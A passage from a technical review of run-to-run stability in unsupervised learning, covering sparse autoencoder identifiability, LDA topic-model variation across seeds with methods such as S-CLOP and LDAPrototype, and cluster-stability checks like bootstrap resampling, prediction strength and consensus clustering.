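Even if every run found the same dictionary, the activations could differ. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves this by constructing a dictionary with two extra directions in the plane of two others. With $k=2$, for example, the dictionary could contain (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The input (1, 1) is then the sum of the first two directions, each with activation 1, and also the sum of the last two, each with activation 0.75. Both decompositions are exact and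 use two features, but they share no active features.

They prove that, for such a dictionary, any continuous encoder with at most $k$ active features has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs. The reconstructions need only make some use of the plane in question. The theorem proves only that such dictionaries exist, and its example is extreme because all the directions lie in a $k$-dimensional space. But it does show that matching dictionaries do not guarantee matching activations.

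Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result, based on the restricted isometry property:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

For a small $\delta$, this means that directions that can be active together are nearly at right angles. The classical version must hold for every sparse $z$, which is infeasible to check. The approximate version must hold only for the combined set of features active on any two inputs that actually occur. The four directions above fail the approximate version if inputs use both pairs, because four vectors in a plane can cancel to zero.

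The theorem takes two SAEs that both satisfy the approximate property with $\delta<1$ and have a reconstruction error of at most $\epsilon$ on every input. The data must also be varied enough. For each feature there must be two inputs on which it is the only active feature in common, and when a given set of features is active, their activations must vary independently enough to fill out all $k$ dimensions. Then a single reordering of the features, with changes of sign where needed, brings the two dictionaries close together:

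$$\lVert d_i - s_i d'_{\pi(i)}\rVert \le 2\rho,\qquad \rho=\Big(1+\frac{2}{\alpha}\Big)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction of one SAE, $d'_{\pi(i)}$ is its partner in the other, and $s_i$ is 1 or −1. The number $\alpha$ depends only on $\delta$ and is 1 when $\delta=0$, and $\zeta$ measures how varied the activations are. The same reordering aligns the activations, and both differences shrink to zero as $\epsilon$ does. The proof resembles the argument about planes in that it first matches the subspaces of the two SAEs and then finds single features where subspaces meet.

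Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. In doing so, they found that their original assumption about varied activations was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. The Lean proof verifies the main argument and the bounds, but the step from the new assumption to a sufficiently varied batch of inputs is proved only on paper.

With $k=40$ and activations scaled to length 1, the proof requires $\epsilon$ to be less than 0.007, even in the ideal case of $\delta=0$. A TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, had a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to an error of about 0.4. They also measured how far the dictionaries were from the isometry property on average, but the theorem concerns the worst case. The result therefore explains which properties make SAEs more stable, but it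 does not guarantee that any current SAE is stable.

The requirement that features occur separately is also doubtful for language. If a feature for dogs is never active without a feature for animals, no two inputs share only the dog feature. An SAE could then merge the two directions on inputs about dogs and use one fewer active feature. Tang and colleagues find that such hierarchies produce local optima in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one.

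### Instability from the encoder

All the uniqueness results assume a method that finds the right sparse activations. A standard SAE uses an encoder for this, a single matrix followed by a ReLU or TopK step. *Beyond SAEs* shows that this encoder can give poor activations even with a nearly perfect dictionary. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that it cannot recover every sparse set of activations when there are more features than dimensions.

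If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.3 and both features have activation 1, projecting the input onto either direction gives 1.3 instead of 1. The encoder can correct for this with other weights, but to be right for every combination of two or more features, it would have to remove the interference between every pair. The product of the encoder and decoder matrices would then be the $n \times n$ identity matrix, where $n$ is the number of features. That is impossible because the input has only $d$ dimensions, and $d$ is smaller than $n$.

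Song and colleagues argue for the stability of TopK SAEs by showing that a dictionary $D$ satisfies the spark condition if the encoder recovers every $k$-sparse code $z$ exactly from $Dz$. They expect training to push SAEs towards this. The argument is weakened because a standard encoder can recover the codes for many of the activations that occur in practice, but not for all possible ones.

The amortisation gap is the difference between the loss with the encoder's activations and the loss with the best sparse activations. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this gap can remain even when better sparse codes exist. An encoder that cannot be accurate on every input has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others, and this trade-off may differ between two runs. Because training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, these differences can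 also affect the dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues tested this by replacing the standard encoder with one that refines its activations in five steps. They used an SAE they had modified for stability and compared runs with different seeds. The overlap in the table is the Jaccard index of the active features after matching.

| Data | Encoder | Overlap of active features | Average cosine of directions |
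|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random directions | One step | 0.487 | 0.933 |
| Artificial, random directions | Five steps | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-160M | One step | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| Pythia-160M | Five steps | 0.375 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2, an image model | One step | 0.585 | 0.846 |
| DINOv2, an image model | Five steps | 0.356 | 0.807 |

On artificial data, the encoder was clearly the problem. When Nelson and colleagues kept the dictionaries of the one-step SAEs but computed the activations with a separate sparse-coding algorithm, the overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.913. On real activations, the better encoder reduced the reconstruction error but made the runs less alike. The separate algorithm did not help either, giving an overlap of 0.472 on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mainly from optimisation. A more flexible encoder may also give each run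 more ways to fit the same data.

### The general impossibility result

Sparsity could remove the freedom to rotate the factors partly because the data were a linear function of them. If the function can be nonlinear, even non-Gaussian factors are not identifiable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for disentanglement, the search for representations in which each number corresponds to one underlying factor, such as the position or colour of an object in an image. Any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density can be transformed in infinitely many ways into new factors that have the same distribution but each depend on all the old ones. For instance, one can convert each factor to a Gaussian variable, rotate, and convert back.

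A model built on different factors can produce exactly the same data, so a method that sees only the data cannot identify the true factors. The problem remains even with infinite data, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses. A method can succeed only if it favours certain solutions and the data have the structure it favours.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with 50 seeds for each setting. Disentanglement depended more on the random seed and the settings than on the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

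## Topic models run repeatedly on the same documents

LDA can return different topics from the same documents because the probability it is meant to maximise has many local optima (also called local modes). *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data* (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2016) uses topic models as its case study of this problem. The problem matters most when researchers use topics as measurements. Suppose 6% of the words in newspaper A concern jobs and 6% concern taxes, while in newspaper B the figures are 7% and 1%. If one run puts both subjects in an "economy" topic, A appears to cover the economy more than B, by 12% to 8%. If another run puts taxes in an "election" topic, leaving only jobs in the "economy" topic, B appears to cover the economy more, by 7% to 6%.

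### How a random start leads to different topics

After its random start, a Gibbs sampler redraws the topics one word at a time. For word $w$ in document $d$, the probability of drawing topic $k$ is

$$P(k)\propto (n_{dk}+\alpha)\,\frac{n_{kw}+\eta}{n_k+V\eta}$$

Here $n_{dk}$ is the number of other words in the document that currently have topic $k$, $n_{kw}$ is the number of other occurrences of $w$ with that topic, and $n_k$ is the total number of other words with that topic. $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are usually small constants.

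Suppose six other words in a document have topic A and two have topic B, and "strike" makes up 1% of the words in topic A and 4% of those in topic B. Leaving out the constants, the weights are 6 × 1 = 6 for topic A and 2 × 4 = 8 for topic B, so "strike" gets topic B with a probability of 57%.

Each draw changes the counts used for later draws, so chance assignments early in a run can be reinforced. Once most occurrences of "strike", "union" and "wages" have the same topic, each occurrence is likely to keep it, even if moving all three words together to another topic would fit the documents just as well. A sampler that ran forever would eventually visit every mode, but real runs are much shorter. *LDAPrototype* (Rieger, Jentsch and Rahnenführer, 2024) used 200 passes through the words. Variational methods converge to a mode near their starting guess.

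Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but its topics are still just as arbitrary. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about generative AI in education, used LDA with 18 topics and repeated the analysis with five more seeds. Overall quality scores were stable, but the word lists of matched topics had an average Jaccard index of about 0.34, which for ten-word lists means about five shared words. The paper therefore warns that its theme labels describe the run with seed 42 specifically.

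### Grouping the topics of replicated runs

To show users which topics they could rely on, Mantyla and colleagues ran LDA 20 times on 271,236 commit messages (programmers' notes on code changes) from the Firefox web browser. Each run produced 20 topics, for 400 in total. They converted the topics to vectors in which related words count as similar, and divided them into 20 groups with K-medoids, a relative of k-means that uses an actual data point as the centre of each group. They scored each group by the average rank-biased overlap between its topics' ten most probable words.

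The most stable group of topics scored 0.948 and concerned commits that undo earlier changes. Its leading words were "backed", "changeset", "tree", "closed" and "backout". Programmers describe such commits in nearly fixed phrases, which probably explains why every run found this topic. The group with median stability concerned build files, and two of its word lists typically shared about six of ten words. The least stable group scored 0.335, and its leading words were "update", "add" and "https". Mantyla and colleagues found it hard to interpret because such words are common in all kinds of commit messages.

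Some of the instability in that last group may come from how the topics were grouped. The paper lists five topics from the group, and three of them consist mostly of general words such as "update" and "changes". The other two begin with "style" and include "css" or "animation", which suggests web-page design. The procedure did not require each group to contain one topic from each run, so it may have combined two themes. The group of median stability had more than 20 members, so at least one run contributed more than one topic to it.

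### S-CLOP

In a 2020 preprint, Rieger and colleagues addressed this problem with S-CLOP (Similarity of multiple sets by Clustering with Local Pruning), which gives higher scores to groups that contain exactly one topic from each run. For $R$ runs with $K$ topics each, it works as follows.

1. Pool all $R \times K$ topics.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of topics with a Jaccard index that ignores rare words. In the main analysis, a word counts only if it accounts for more than 1/500 of the topic's words, which leaves about 100 words per topic.
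3. Build a tree by hierarchical clustering. Each topic starts alone, and the algorithm repeatedly joins the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the distance between their least similar members.
4. Give every branch $g$ of the tree a disparity score, where $t_r$ is the number of its topics that come from run $r$:

$$U(g)=\frac1R\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{R}|t_r-1|\Big)\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{R}t_r\Big)$$

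5. Start at the top of the tree and split each branch if this lowers the total disparity. Otherwise keep it as a group.
6. Divide the total disparity of the final groups by $K(R-1)$, its value if every topic stood alone, and subtract the result from 1.

With four runs, a perfect group, which has one topic from each run, has a disparity of 0. A group missing a topic from one run has a disparity of ¼ × 1 × 3 = 0.75, and so does a single topic (¼ × 3 × 1). Combining two perfect groups would give ¼ × 4 × 8 = 8, so the algorithm keeps them apart. The formula includes the second factor for this purpose, because without it combining two perfect groups would add no more disparity than splitting one.

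The main test used *USA Today* articles from June to November 2016. Rieger and colleagues chose four runs of 50 topics from a set of 10,000 runs. Three were typical of the set and one was among the least typical. The 200 topics formed 61 groups with a total disparity of 25, so the score was 1 − 25/150 = 0.83. When they instead cut the whole tree at a single height, as is common, the score was at most 0.3.

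All four runs found topics on the Trump and Clinton campaigns and on Olympic medals. Seven topics had no counterpart in any other run, and four of the seven came from Run 4. Run 4's distinctive topics included "Video Games", "Gender Debate", "TV Sports" and "Terrorism". An analyst with Run 4 might have reported terrorism as one of the newspaper's 50 main themes, while an analyst with another run might not have listed it separately. All the runs used the same articles, so the others must have described those about terrorism with different topics. A topic could also recur without being interesting, since each run had between four and six topics made up of uninformative common words.

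For two runs, S-CLOP is the share of topics that have a partner in the other run, because a pair with one topic from each run has no disparity and a single topic has a disparity of 0.5. The average for the *USA Today* articles was 0.84, which means that about eight of the 50 topics in a run had no partner. The method sets no minimum similarity for a pair, so two topics that share few words can still count as partners if each has no better match. S-CLOP can therefore be high even when the Jaccard index of matched word lists is as low as in the Reddit study.

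### Choosing a prototype run

The LDAPrototype method runs LDA many times and keeps the run with the highest average S-CLOP score against the others. To test it, Rieger and colleagues selected a prototype from 100 runs, repeated this 100 times with new runs, and compared the prototypes.

| Collection | Documents | Topics | Similarity of ordinary runs | Similarity of prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
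| Wikinews, economy | 1,855 | 20 | 0.896 | 0.945 |
| Wikinews, politics | 4,178 | 30 | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| German tweets about the coronavirus | 3,706,740 | 25 | 0.874 | 0.911 |
| *USA Today* | 7,453 | 50 | 0.843 | 0.886 |
| *New York Times* | 1,993,182 | 100 | 0.798 | not tested |

For *USA Today*, the number of topics without a partner fell from about eight per run to about six. The distance from a perfect score fell from 0.1575 to 0.1142, which is a reduction of 27%, although Rieger and colleagues report it as 38%. Choosing the best of only ten runs raised the score to 0.862, and they recommend using at least 50. Finding one prototype for the *New York Times* from 50 runs took about 130 days.

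They also compared the prototype with two common ways of choosing a run. Choosing by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the documents' words, raised the similarity of the chosen runs to 0.867. Choosing by coherence, which measures how often a topic's leading words appear together in other texts (here, Wikipedia), raised it only to 0.849.

In the table, the scores follow the number of topics more closely than the number of documents. This pattern may depend on the score used. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025), which compares whole models instead of matching topics, found that the seed mattered most with five topics and least with 200.

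A prototype is still an ordinary LDA run, so researchers can use everything it contains, including the topic assigned to each word. Choosing it by a fixed rule also stops them from picking the run that best supports their hypothesis. But the rule favours topics that appear in most runs, so the prototype is likely to miss a real theme that forms a separate topic in only a few, as terrorism might in the *USA Today* articles.

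### Repeated runs compared with the true topics

Magsarjav, Humphries and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying consistency and accuracy of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, tested whether topics that recur are also correct. They generated artificial documents using the process LDA assumes, so they knew the true topics. Each collection had 1,000 documents, a vocabulary of 1,000 words and ten topics. They generated 50 collections for each of five ways of drawing the topics' word probabilities. They then fitted LDA to each collection 50 times, with different seeds, for every number of topics from seven to 13, but compared the results with the true topics only when the number was ten.

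For each collection $i$, they computed the mean $\bar m_i$ and the variance $v_i$ of the similarity scores. The best possible result is a mean of 1 and a variance of 0, and their instability measure is the average distance from that point over the $t$ collections:

$$\text{Instability}=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sqrt{(\bar m_i-1)^2+v_i^2}$$

The variance contributes little to the measure because it cannot exceed 0.25 for scores between 0 and 1, and the formula squares it. For example, with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.02, the measure is 0.201, while 1 minus the mean is 0.2.

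Magsarjav and colleagues computed the measure twice, once by comparing the runs with each other and once by comparing them with the true topics. They did this for three similarity scores. In most cases, the runs were more similar to each other than to the truth:

| Word probabilities drawn from | Jensen-Shannon (all words) | Jaccard (top ten words) | Rank-biased overlap (top ten words) |
|---|---|---|---|
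| Dirichlet distribution, parameter 0.0001 | Runs closer to each other | Runs closer to each other | Runs closer to each other |
| Dirichlet distribution, parameter 0.001 | Runs closer to each other | Runs closer to each other | Runs closer to each other |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 1 | Runs closer to each other | Runs closer to each other, by less | About equal |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 10 | Runs closer to each other | Runs closer to each other | Runs closer to each other |
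| Uniform distribution, no words shared between topics | Runs closer to each other | Instability near 0 in both comparisons | Runs closer to the truth |

When topics shared no words, LDA found the right leading words but estimated their probabilities inaccurately. Similarly, in real documents, topics with distinctive vocabulary, such as the Olympics or undone commits, recurred most reliably.

The gap has at least two possible causes other than LDA repeatedly settling on the wrong themes, so the results do not show that it did. One is that all runs on a collection are fitted to the same sample of words, which differs by chance from the true probabilities. If a word has a true probability of 1% in a topic but makes up 1.3% of the words drawn from it, every good fit will give an estimate near 1.3%. The runs will then agree with each other better than with the truth, even if all of them have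 found the right topic.

The other cause affects the Dirichlet simulations, which use 1,000 words and a parameter of 0.0001 for each. With these settings, the most probable word takes more than 90% of a topic's probability on average. The lower-ranked words in a topic's true top ten would almost never occur, and the simulation added missing words to the documents partly at random, so no method could recover the true top ten from the documents. The study is therefore better evidence that agreement between runs cannot reveal shared errors than evidence of the size of LDA's errors.

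Magsarjav and colleagues also ran LDA 50 times for each of several numbers of topics on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 internet posts with 20 labelled categories. In the same runs, the topics' leading words were most repeatable with about 20 topics, but their full word distributions were most repeatable with 15, the smallest number tried.

### Matrix factorisation, embeddings and neural models

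Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates the table of word counts as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries. One holds each word's weight in each topic, and the other holds each topic's weight in each document. NMF usually starts from random values too, but it has been steadier than LDA in direct comparisons. *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017) compares 100 runs of each method on *New York Times* articles from 2003. The top-ten word lists differed by an average of 0.31 for NMF and 0.47 for LDA, where 0 means no difference. Agreement on which documents belong together was 0.78 for NMF and 0.66 for LDA, so neither method was fully repeatable.

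*FutureLens* (2026), which tracks topics in scholarly texts, compared runs with different seeds and found an adjusted Rand index of 0.42 to 0.74 for NMF and 0.22 to 0.26 for LDA. Coherence hardly changed from seed to seed, so a researcher who checked only coherence would have missed the instability. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) reports consistently high stability across random starts, even with more than 25 topics.

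BERTopic, a popular newer method, uses a language model to turn each document into a vector, then compresses the vectors and clusters them. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of radicalisation by the QAnon conspiracy theory, compared it with two other methods on 12,747 posts, running each method three times with 50 topics. The adjusted Rand index was 0.87 for BERTopic, 0.53 for a method that uses a large language model to find the topics, and 0.14 for LDA. *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports a lower figure of about 0.72 for standard implementations of this kind of clustering.

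These comparisons probably make LDA's topics look less stable than they are. The adjusted Rand index requires a single topic for each document, but LDA describes documents as mixtures of topics. If a document is 40% one topic and 38% another, a small change in the proportions can give it a different label even though both topics recur. This is more likely with short posts because they contain few words for estimating the proportions.

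Using a neural network does not by itself make topics more stable. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) compared ten runs of D-VAE, a neural topic model, with ten runs of LDA in the widely used program MALLET. For a topic about the weather, even the closest match from another D-VAE run shared fewer words with the original topic than the matches from other MALLET runs did. Each run also had different randomly chosen settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the seed. The paper suggests that neural models may find narrower topics that differ from run to run, and that if so, combining topics from several runs could work better than using any single run.

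## Clusterings under restarts, bootstrap samples and consensus checks

Clusterings are easier to compare across runs than topic models because each item usually belongs to exactly one cluster. Several checks rerun a clustering algorithm many times and measure how often the same items end up together. The simplest changes only the starting centres.

### Restarting k-means on galaxy data

Turner, Kelvin and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible k-means clustering in galaxy feature data from the GAMA survey*, applied this check to 7,338 nearby galaxies. They described each galaxy by its stellar mass, colour, radius, rate of star formation relative to its mass, and Sérsic index, which measures how concentrated its light is. They then ran k-means 200 times for each number of clusters $k$ from 2 to 15. For each run, they picked the first centre at random from the galaxies and favoured galaxies with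 features far from the existing centres when picking the rest, which makes poor local optima less likely.

To compare two runs, they counted the galaxies in every combination of a cluster $a$ from one run and a cluster $b$ from the other. If $o_{ab}$ is this count and $e_{ab}$ is the count expected for unrelated clusterings of the same sizes, their score, Cramér's V, is

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(k-1)}\sum_{a,b}\frac{(o_{ab}-e_{ab})^2}{e_{ab}}}$$

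where $N$ is the number of galaxies. Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. For two clusters of 50 points each, V falls to 0.8 if five points from each cluster move to the other. Turner and colleagues gave each run its median V against the other runs with the same $k$. The scores fell into two ranges with a gap at about 0.9, which they used as the threshold for this dataset.

| Number of clusters | Runs with a median V above 0.9 | Result with bootstrap samples |
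|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 of 200 | Still among the most stable |
| 3 | 199 of 200 | Still among the most stable |
| 4 | 123 of 200 | Still two groups of solutions |
| 5 | 200 of 200 | Still among the most stable |
| 6 | 200 of 200 | Still among the most stable, but with a larger drop |
| 7 | 113 of 200 | Unstable |
| 8 to 15 | Scores mostly lower and widely spread | Unstable |

With six clusters, the runs differed by at most about 100 galaxies. With the unstable higher numbers, they differed by thousands.

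The galaxies form a red group, mostly massive and with little star formation, and a larger blue group, mostly smaller and still forming stars. The three-cluster solution has one red cluster and two blue ones. A fourth centre can either split the red group or split the blue group again, which explains the result for four clusters. Five centres allow both splits. If the 123 runs found one of the four-cluster solutions and the remaining 77 found the other, two runs chosen at random would give the same solution only 52% of the time. Keeping only the run with the smallest squared distances, a common practice, would have hidden the alternative here.

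Turner and colleagues showed the same effect on 5,000 artificial points in five slightly overlapping groups, centred on the corners of a regular pentagon. With five clusters, all 200 runs found practically the same solution, and V between two example runs was 0.999. With four clusters, each run had to merge two groups. Different runs merged different pairs, so V between two example runs was only 0.66. With six clusters, each run had to split a group, and V was 0.85.

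Real data are less symmetrical, so several numbers of clusters can be stable, as with the galaxies. The solutions with more clusters mostly subdivided the clusters in those with fewer, but about 6% of galaxies did not fit this pattern between two and three clusters, 21% between three and five, and 15% between five and six. Stability narrowed the choice to four candidates, and Turner and colleagues preferred six clusters because they found them the most useful for studying how galaxies evolve.

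For the bootstrap check, the researchers drew 7,338 new samples with replacement, each of 7,338 galaxies. They ran k-means once on each sample and then assigned every original galaxy to the nearest resulting centre. Agreement fell for every number of clusters. With seven clusters, the large group of agreeing runs disappeared, so that agreement had depended on exactly which galaxies were in the sample.

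These results combine the effects of the sample and the starting centres, which Henelius, Puolamäki and colleagues (2016) point out in *Clustering with Confidence* are hard to separate. Restarts caused almost no disagreement when there were two, three, five or six clusters, so most of the disagreement that the bootstrap added for those numbers probably came from the sample.

### Choosing the number of clusters by resampling

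Researchers also use resampling to choose the number of clusters, assuming that the right number gives repeatable results. The samples contain different points, so these procedures need a way to compare clusterings across samples.

Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon (2002), in *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data*, compare only the points that both samples contain:

1. Draw two random subsamples, each with the same large fraction of the data, and divide each into $k$ clusters.
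2. Keep the points that are in both subsamples, and compute the similarity of the two clusterings on those points, for example with the Jaccard index.
3. Repeat this for 100 pairs of subsamples, and plot the distribution of the similarities.
4. Do the same for other values of $k$, and choose the largest one before the similarities stop being concentrated near 1 and spread out.

The procedure never has to assign a point outside a sample to a cluster, so it works with any clustering algorithm. Ben-Hur and colleagues use the whole distribution of similarities between pairs of clusterings because they found the average insufficient. An average of 0.8 could mean that all pairs are moderately similar, or that some are identical and others very different, as with the four-cluster galaxy solutions.

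They tested the procedure on 208 yeast genes from five known functional classes. The similarities stayed near 1 up to four clusters, not counting a single outlying gene, and spread out with five. The clusters matched the known classes well, except that they merged two strongly overlapping classes, both involved in producing energy. On random points spread evenly through a cube, no number of clusters stood out.

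Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, argue that this procedure can choose too many clusters. If the data have ten true clusters and the analyst asks for eleven, one cluster splits and the other nine stay the same. The similarity is then still about 0.9. Their alternative, prediction strength, depends on the worst cluster instead:

1. Divide the data at random into a training half and a test half, and divide each half into $k$ clusters.
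2. Assign every test point to the nearest training centre.
3. For each test cluster, compute the share of its pairs of points that have the same nearest training centre.
4. Take the lowest of these $k$ shares, and average it over several random divisions of the data.
5. Choose the largest $k$ for which the average is at least 0.8 or 0.9.

For one division of the data, the formula is

$$ps(k)=\min_{1\le j\le k}\frac{1}{n_j(n_j-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'\in A_j}D_{ii'}$$

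where $A_j$ is the $j$th test cluster, $n_j$ is its size, and $D_{ii'}$ is 1 if points $i$ and $i'$ have the same nearest training centre and 0 otherwise. Suppose a test cluster has ten points, and nine of them are nearest to one training centre and the tenth to another. Then 36 of the 45 pairs stay together, so the share is 0.80. If the points divide eight to two, it is only 29/45, or 0.64.

Tibshirani and Walther prove that, for round clusters of equal size that lie far apart, the prediction strength of k-means approaches 1 at the true number of clusters as the data grow. With more clusters than that, it is at most about two thirds, so a threshold of 0.8 separates the two cases. In simulations, the method found three well-separated clusters in 49 of 50 datasets. With four overlapping clusters, it found the right number in only one of 50 datasets and found a single cluster in 35. Prediction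 strength can therefore be low even when there are real clusters, if they overlap.

Assigning points to the nearest centre suits k-means because k-means forms its clusters that way. Other algorithms can produce long or irregular clusters, in which a point may be closer to another cluster's centre. Akhanli and Hennig therefore match the assignment rule to the algorithm. Three of the algorithms in the table are linkage methods, which build clusters by repeatedly joining the two closest groups and differ in how they measure closeness.

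| Clustering algorithm | Where a new point goes |
|---|---|
| k-means | The cluster with the nearest centre |
| Single linkage | The cluster that contains the nearest point |
| Complete linkage | The cluster whose furthest member is nearest |
| Average linkage | The cluster with the smallest average distance to the point |
| Gaussian mixture | The most probable cluster, given each cluster's centre, size and shape |

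Fang and Wang (2012) use such rules to compare two bootstrap samples on the whole dataset. Haslbeck and Wulff (2016), in *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw two bootstrap samples, and divide each into $k$ clusters.
2. Use each of the two clusterings to assign every point in the original data to a cluster, including points that were not in the sample.
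3. Compute the share of pairs of points that are together in one clustering and apart in the other.
4. Repeat this many times, average the shares, and choose the $k$ with the lowest average instability.

A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original points, because it draws some of them more than once. Two samples share only about 40%, so assigning the remaining points to clusters lets the comparison use much more of the data. Haslbeck and Wulff also tried a version that uses only the shared points, and its instability scores correlated at 0.98 or higher with those of the full version, so the choice matters little in practice.

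A bigger problem is that instability falls automatically as the number of clusters grows. It equals one minus the plain Rand index, so it has the same weakness. Two unrelated clusterings with $k$ equally sized clusters disagree on $\frac{2}{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$ of pairs, which is 50% for two clusters, 18% for ten and 4% for 50.

Haslbeck and Wulff generated 100 datasets with three clusters of 50 points and considered every number of clusters from two to 50. Fang and Wang's procedure chose three clusters in 68 datasets and 20 or more in the other 32. When the data had seven clusters, it always chose 20 or more. Haslbeck and Wulff divided the instability by the value expected if the points were assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes. With this correction, the procedure chose the correct number in all 100 datasets with three clusters and in 87 of those with seven.

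Even with the correction, the procedure cannot return a single cluster, meaning no cluster structure, because its search starts at two. Prediction strength can, because its value for one cluster is always 1, and the method returns one cluster if no larger number passes the threshold.

### Differences between clusters in the same run

A single score for a whole clustering can hide large differences between its clusters. In the six-cluster galaxy solution, almost all the galaxies stayed in the same clusters when Turner and colleagues restarted k-means, but the bootstrap samples affected some clusters much more than others. The lower end of the uncertainty range for the typical mass was 11% below the reported value for the cluster of massive red galaxies and 48% below it for a cluster of small, compact blue galaxies.

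Tibshirani and Walther's analysis of 85 breast cancer patients shows that a low overall score can likewise hide a clear difference between two groups. An earlier study had used the activity of the patients' genes to identify at least four classes of tumour. Tibshirani and Walther divided the patients into two, three and four clusters with a hierarchical method, which gave prediction strengths of 0.53, 0.42 and 0.34. All three are far below 0.8, so by this test the data contained no reliable clusters. They then took the four groups two at a time and measured how well k-means could separate each pair:

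| | Luminal A | Normal | Basal/ERBB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminal B/C | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Luminal A | | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Normal | | | 0.62 or 0.64 |

(The published table gives two values for the last pair.) The luminal B/C group was clearly distinct from the normal group and fairly distinct from luminal A, but the normal group was hard to separate from luminal A or basal/ERBB2. The score of 0.34 for four clusters does not show these differences between pairs.

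The pairwise scores are probably somewhat too high because the groups came from clustering the same patients. They are also not a direct test of the original classes, because Tibshirani and Walther used a different algorithm from the earlier study and chose genes that gave a roughly similar grouping.

Hennig (2007), in *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability*, gives every cluster its own score. The method first clusters the original data and then does the following for each of, say, 100 bootstrap samples:

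1. Cluster the bootstrap sample with the same algorithm.
2. For each original cluster, keep only the members that are in the sample.
3. Compute the Jaccard index between these members and every new cluster, and record the highest value.

The original cluster's stability is the average of the recorded values. Suppose a cluster has 50 members, of which 32 are in the bootstrap sample, about the expected number. The most similar new cluster has 30 members, and 24 of them are among the 32. The two sets together contain 32 + 30 − 24 = 38 different points, so the Jaccard index is 24/38, or 0.63.

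The R documentation for the method, *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, suggests how to interpret the average:

| Average Jaccard index | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | The cluster should not be trusted |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | There may be a pattern, but which points belong to it is very uncertain |
| 0.75 or more | The cluster is stable |
| 0.85 or more | The cluster is highly stable |

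The software also counts the bootstrap samples in which each cluster "dissolved" (an index of 0.5 or less) and those in which the method recovered it (an index above 0.75). The example above is in neither category. These counts are useful because an average can be misleading. A cluster that reappears exactly in half of the samples and splits into two equal halves in the rest has an average index of 0.75, but it dissolves half of the time.

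The limit of 0.5 has a mathematical basis. If the index is above 0.5, more than half of the new cluster's members come from the original cluster, so the same new cluster cannot pass this limit for two different original clusters. The other limits are rules of thumb that do not depend on cluster size. If a cluster contains 90% of the data and an unrelated new cluster is the same size, their overlap will contain 81% of the data and together they will cover 99%. The index is then 0.82, which would count as stable even though the agreement is no better than chance. A very large cluster therefore needs to be compared with a null baseline.

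### Consensus clustering

Consensus clustering measures stability for pairs of items. Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, developed it to find classes in gene-expression data, and it became popular in cancer research. For each number of clusters $k$, it works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsamples, for example 100 subsamples that each contain 80% of the items.
2. Divide each subsample into $k$ clusters.
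3. For every pair of items, count the subsamples that contain both, and count how often the two were in the same cluster.
4. Divide the second count by the first, and enter the result in the consensus matrix.

If each subsample contains 80% of the items, a given pair appears together in about 64 of 100 subsamples, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the pair shares a cluster in 48 of those 64, its entry in the consensus matrix is 48/64 = 0.75. The other 36 subsamples do not count because each is missing at least one of the two items.

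According to the documentation of *M3C*, a Bioconductor package for consensus clustering, a perfectly stable clustering would give a matrix of only 0s and 1s. A value in between means that two items were sometimes clustered together and sometimes apart. To compare different numbers of clusters, researchers plot the cumulative distribution of the entries, which is the share of entries at or below each value from 0 to 1. For a perfectly stable clustering, the curve jumps at 0, stays flat, and jumps again at 1. If many pairs have intermediate values, the curve also rises between 0 and 1.

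A common way to choose the number of clusters is to compute the area under this curve for each $k$ and choose the $k$ at which the area stops growing much. Utro (2011), in *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era*, gives an example in which the area levels off at eight clusters, the correct number for that dataset of gene activity in cancer cells. In another example, the area doesn't level off until four clusters, although the correct number is two.

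The area is a poor measure of stability because it always equals one minus the average entry. Suppose an algorithm divides the items into two equal clusters. If the clusters are perfectly stable, about half of the entries are 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is about 0.5. If the algorithm divides the items at random each time, all the entries are close to 0.5. The area is therefore about 0.5 in both cases, although the curves look very different.

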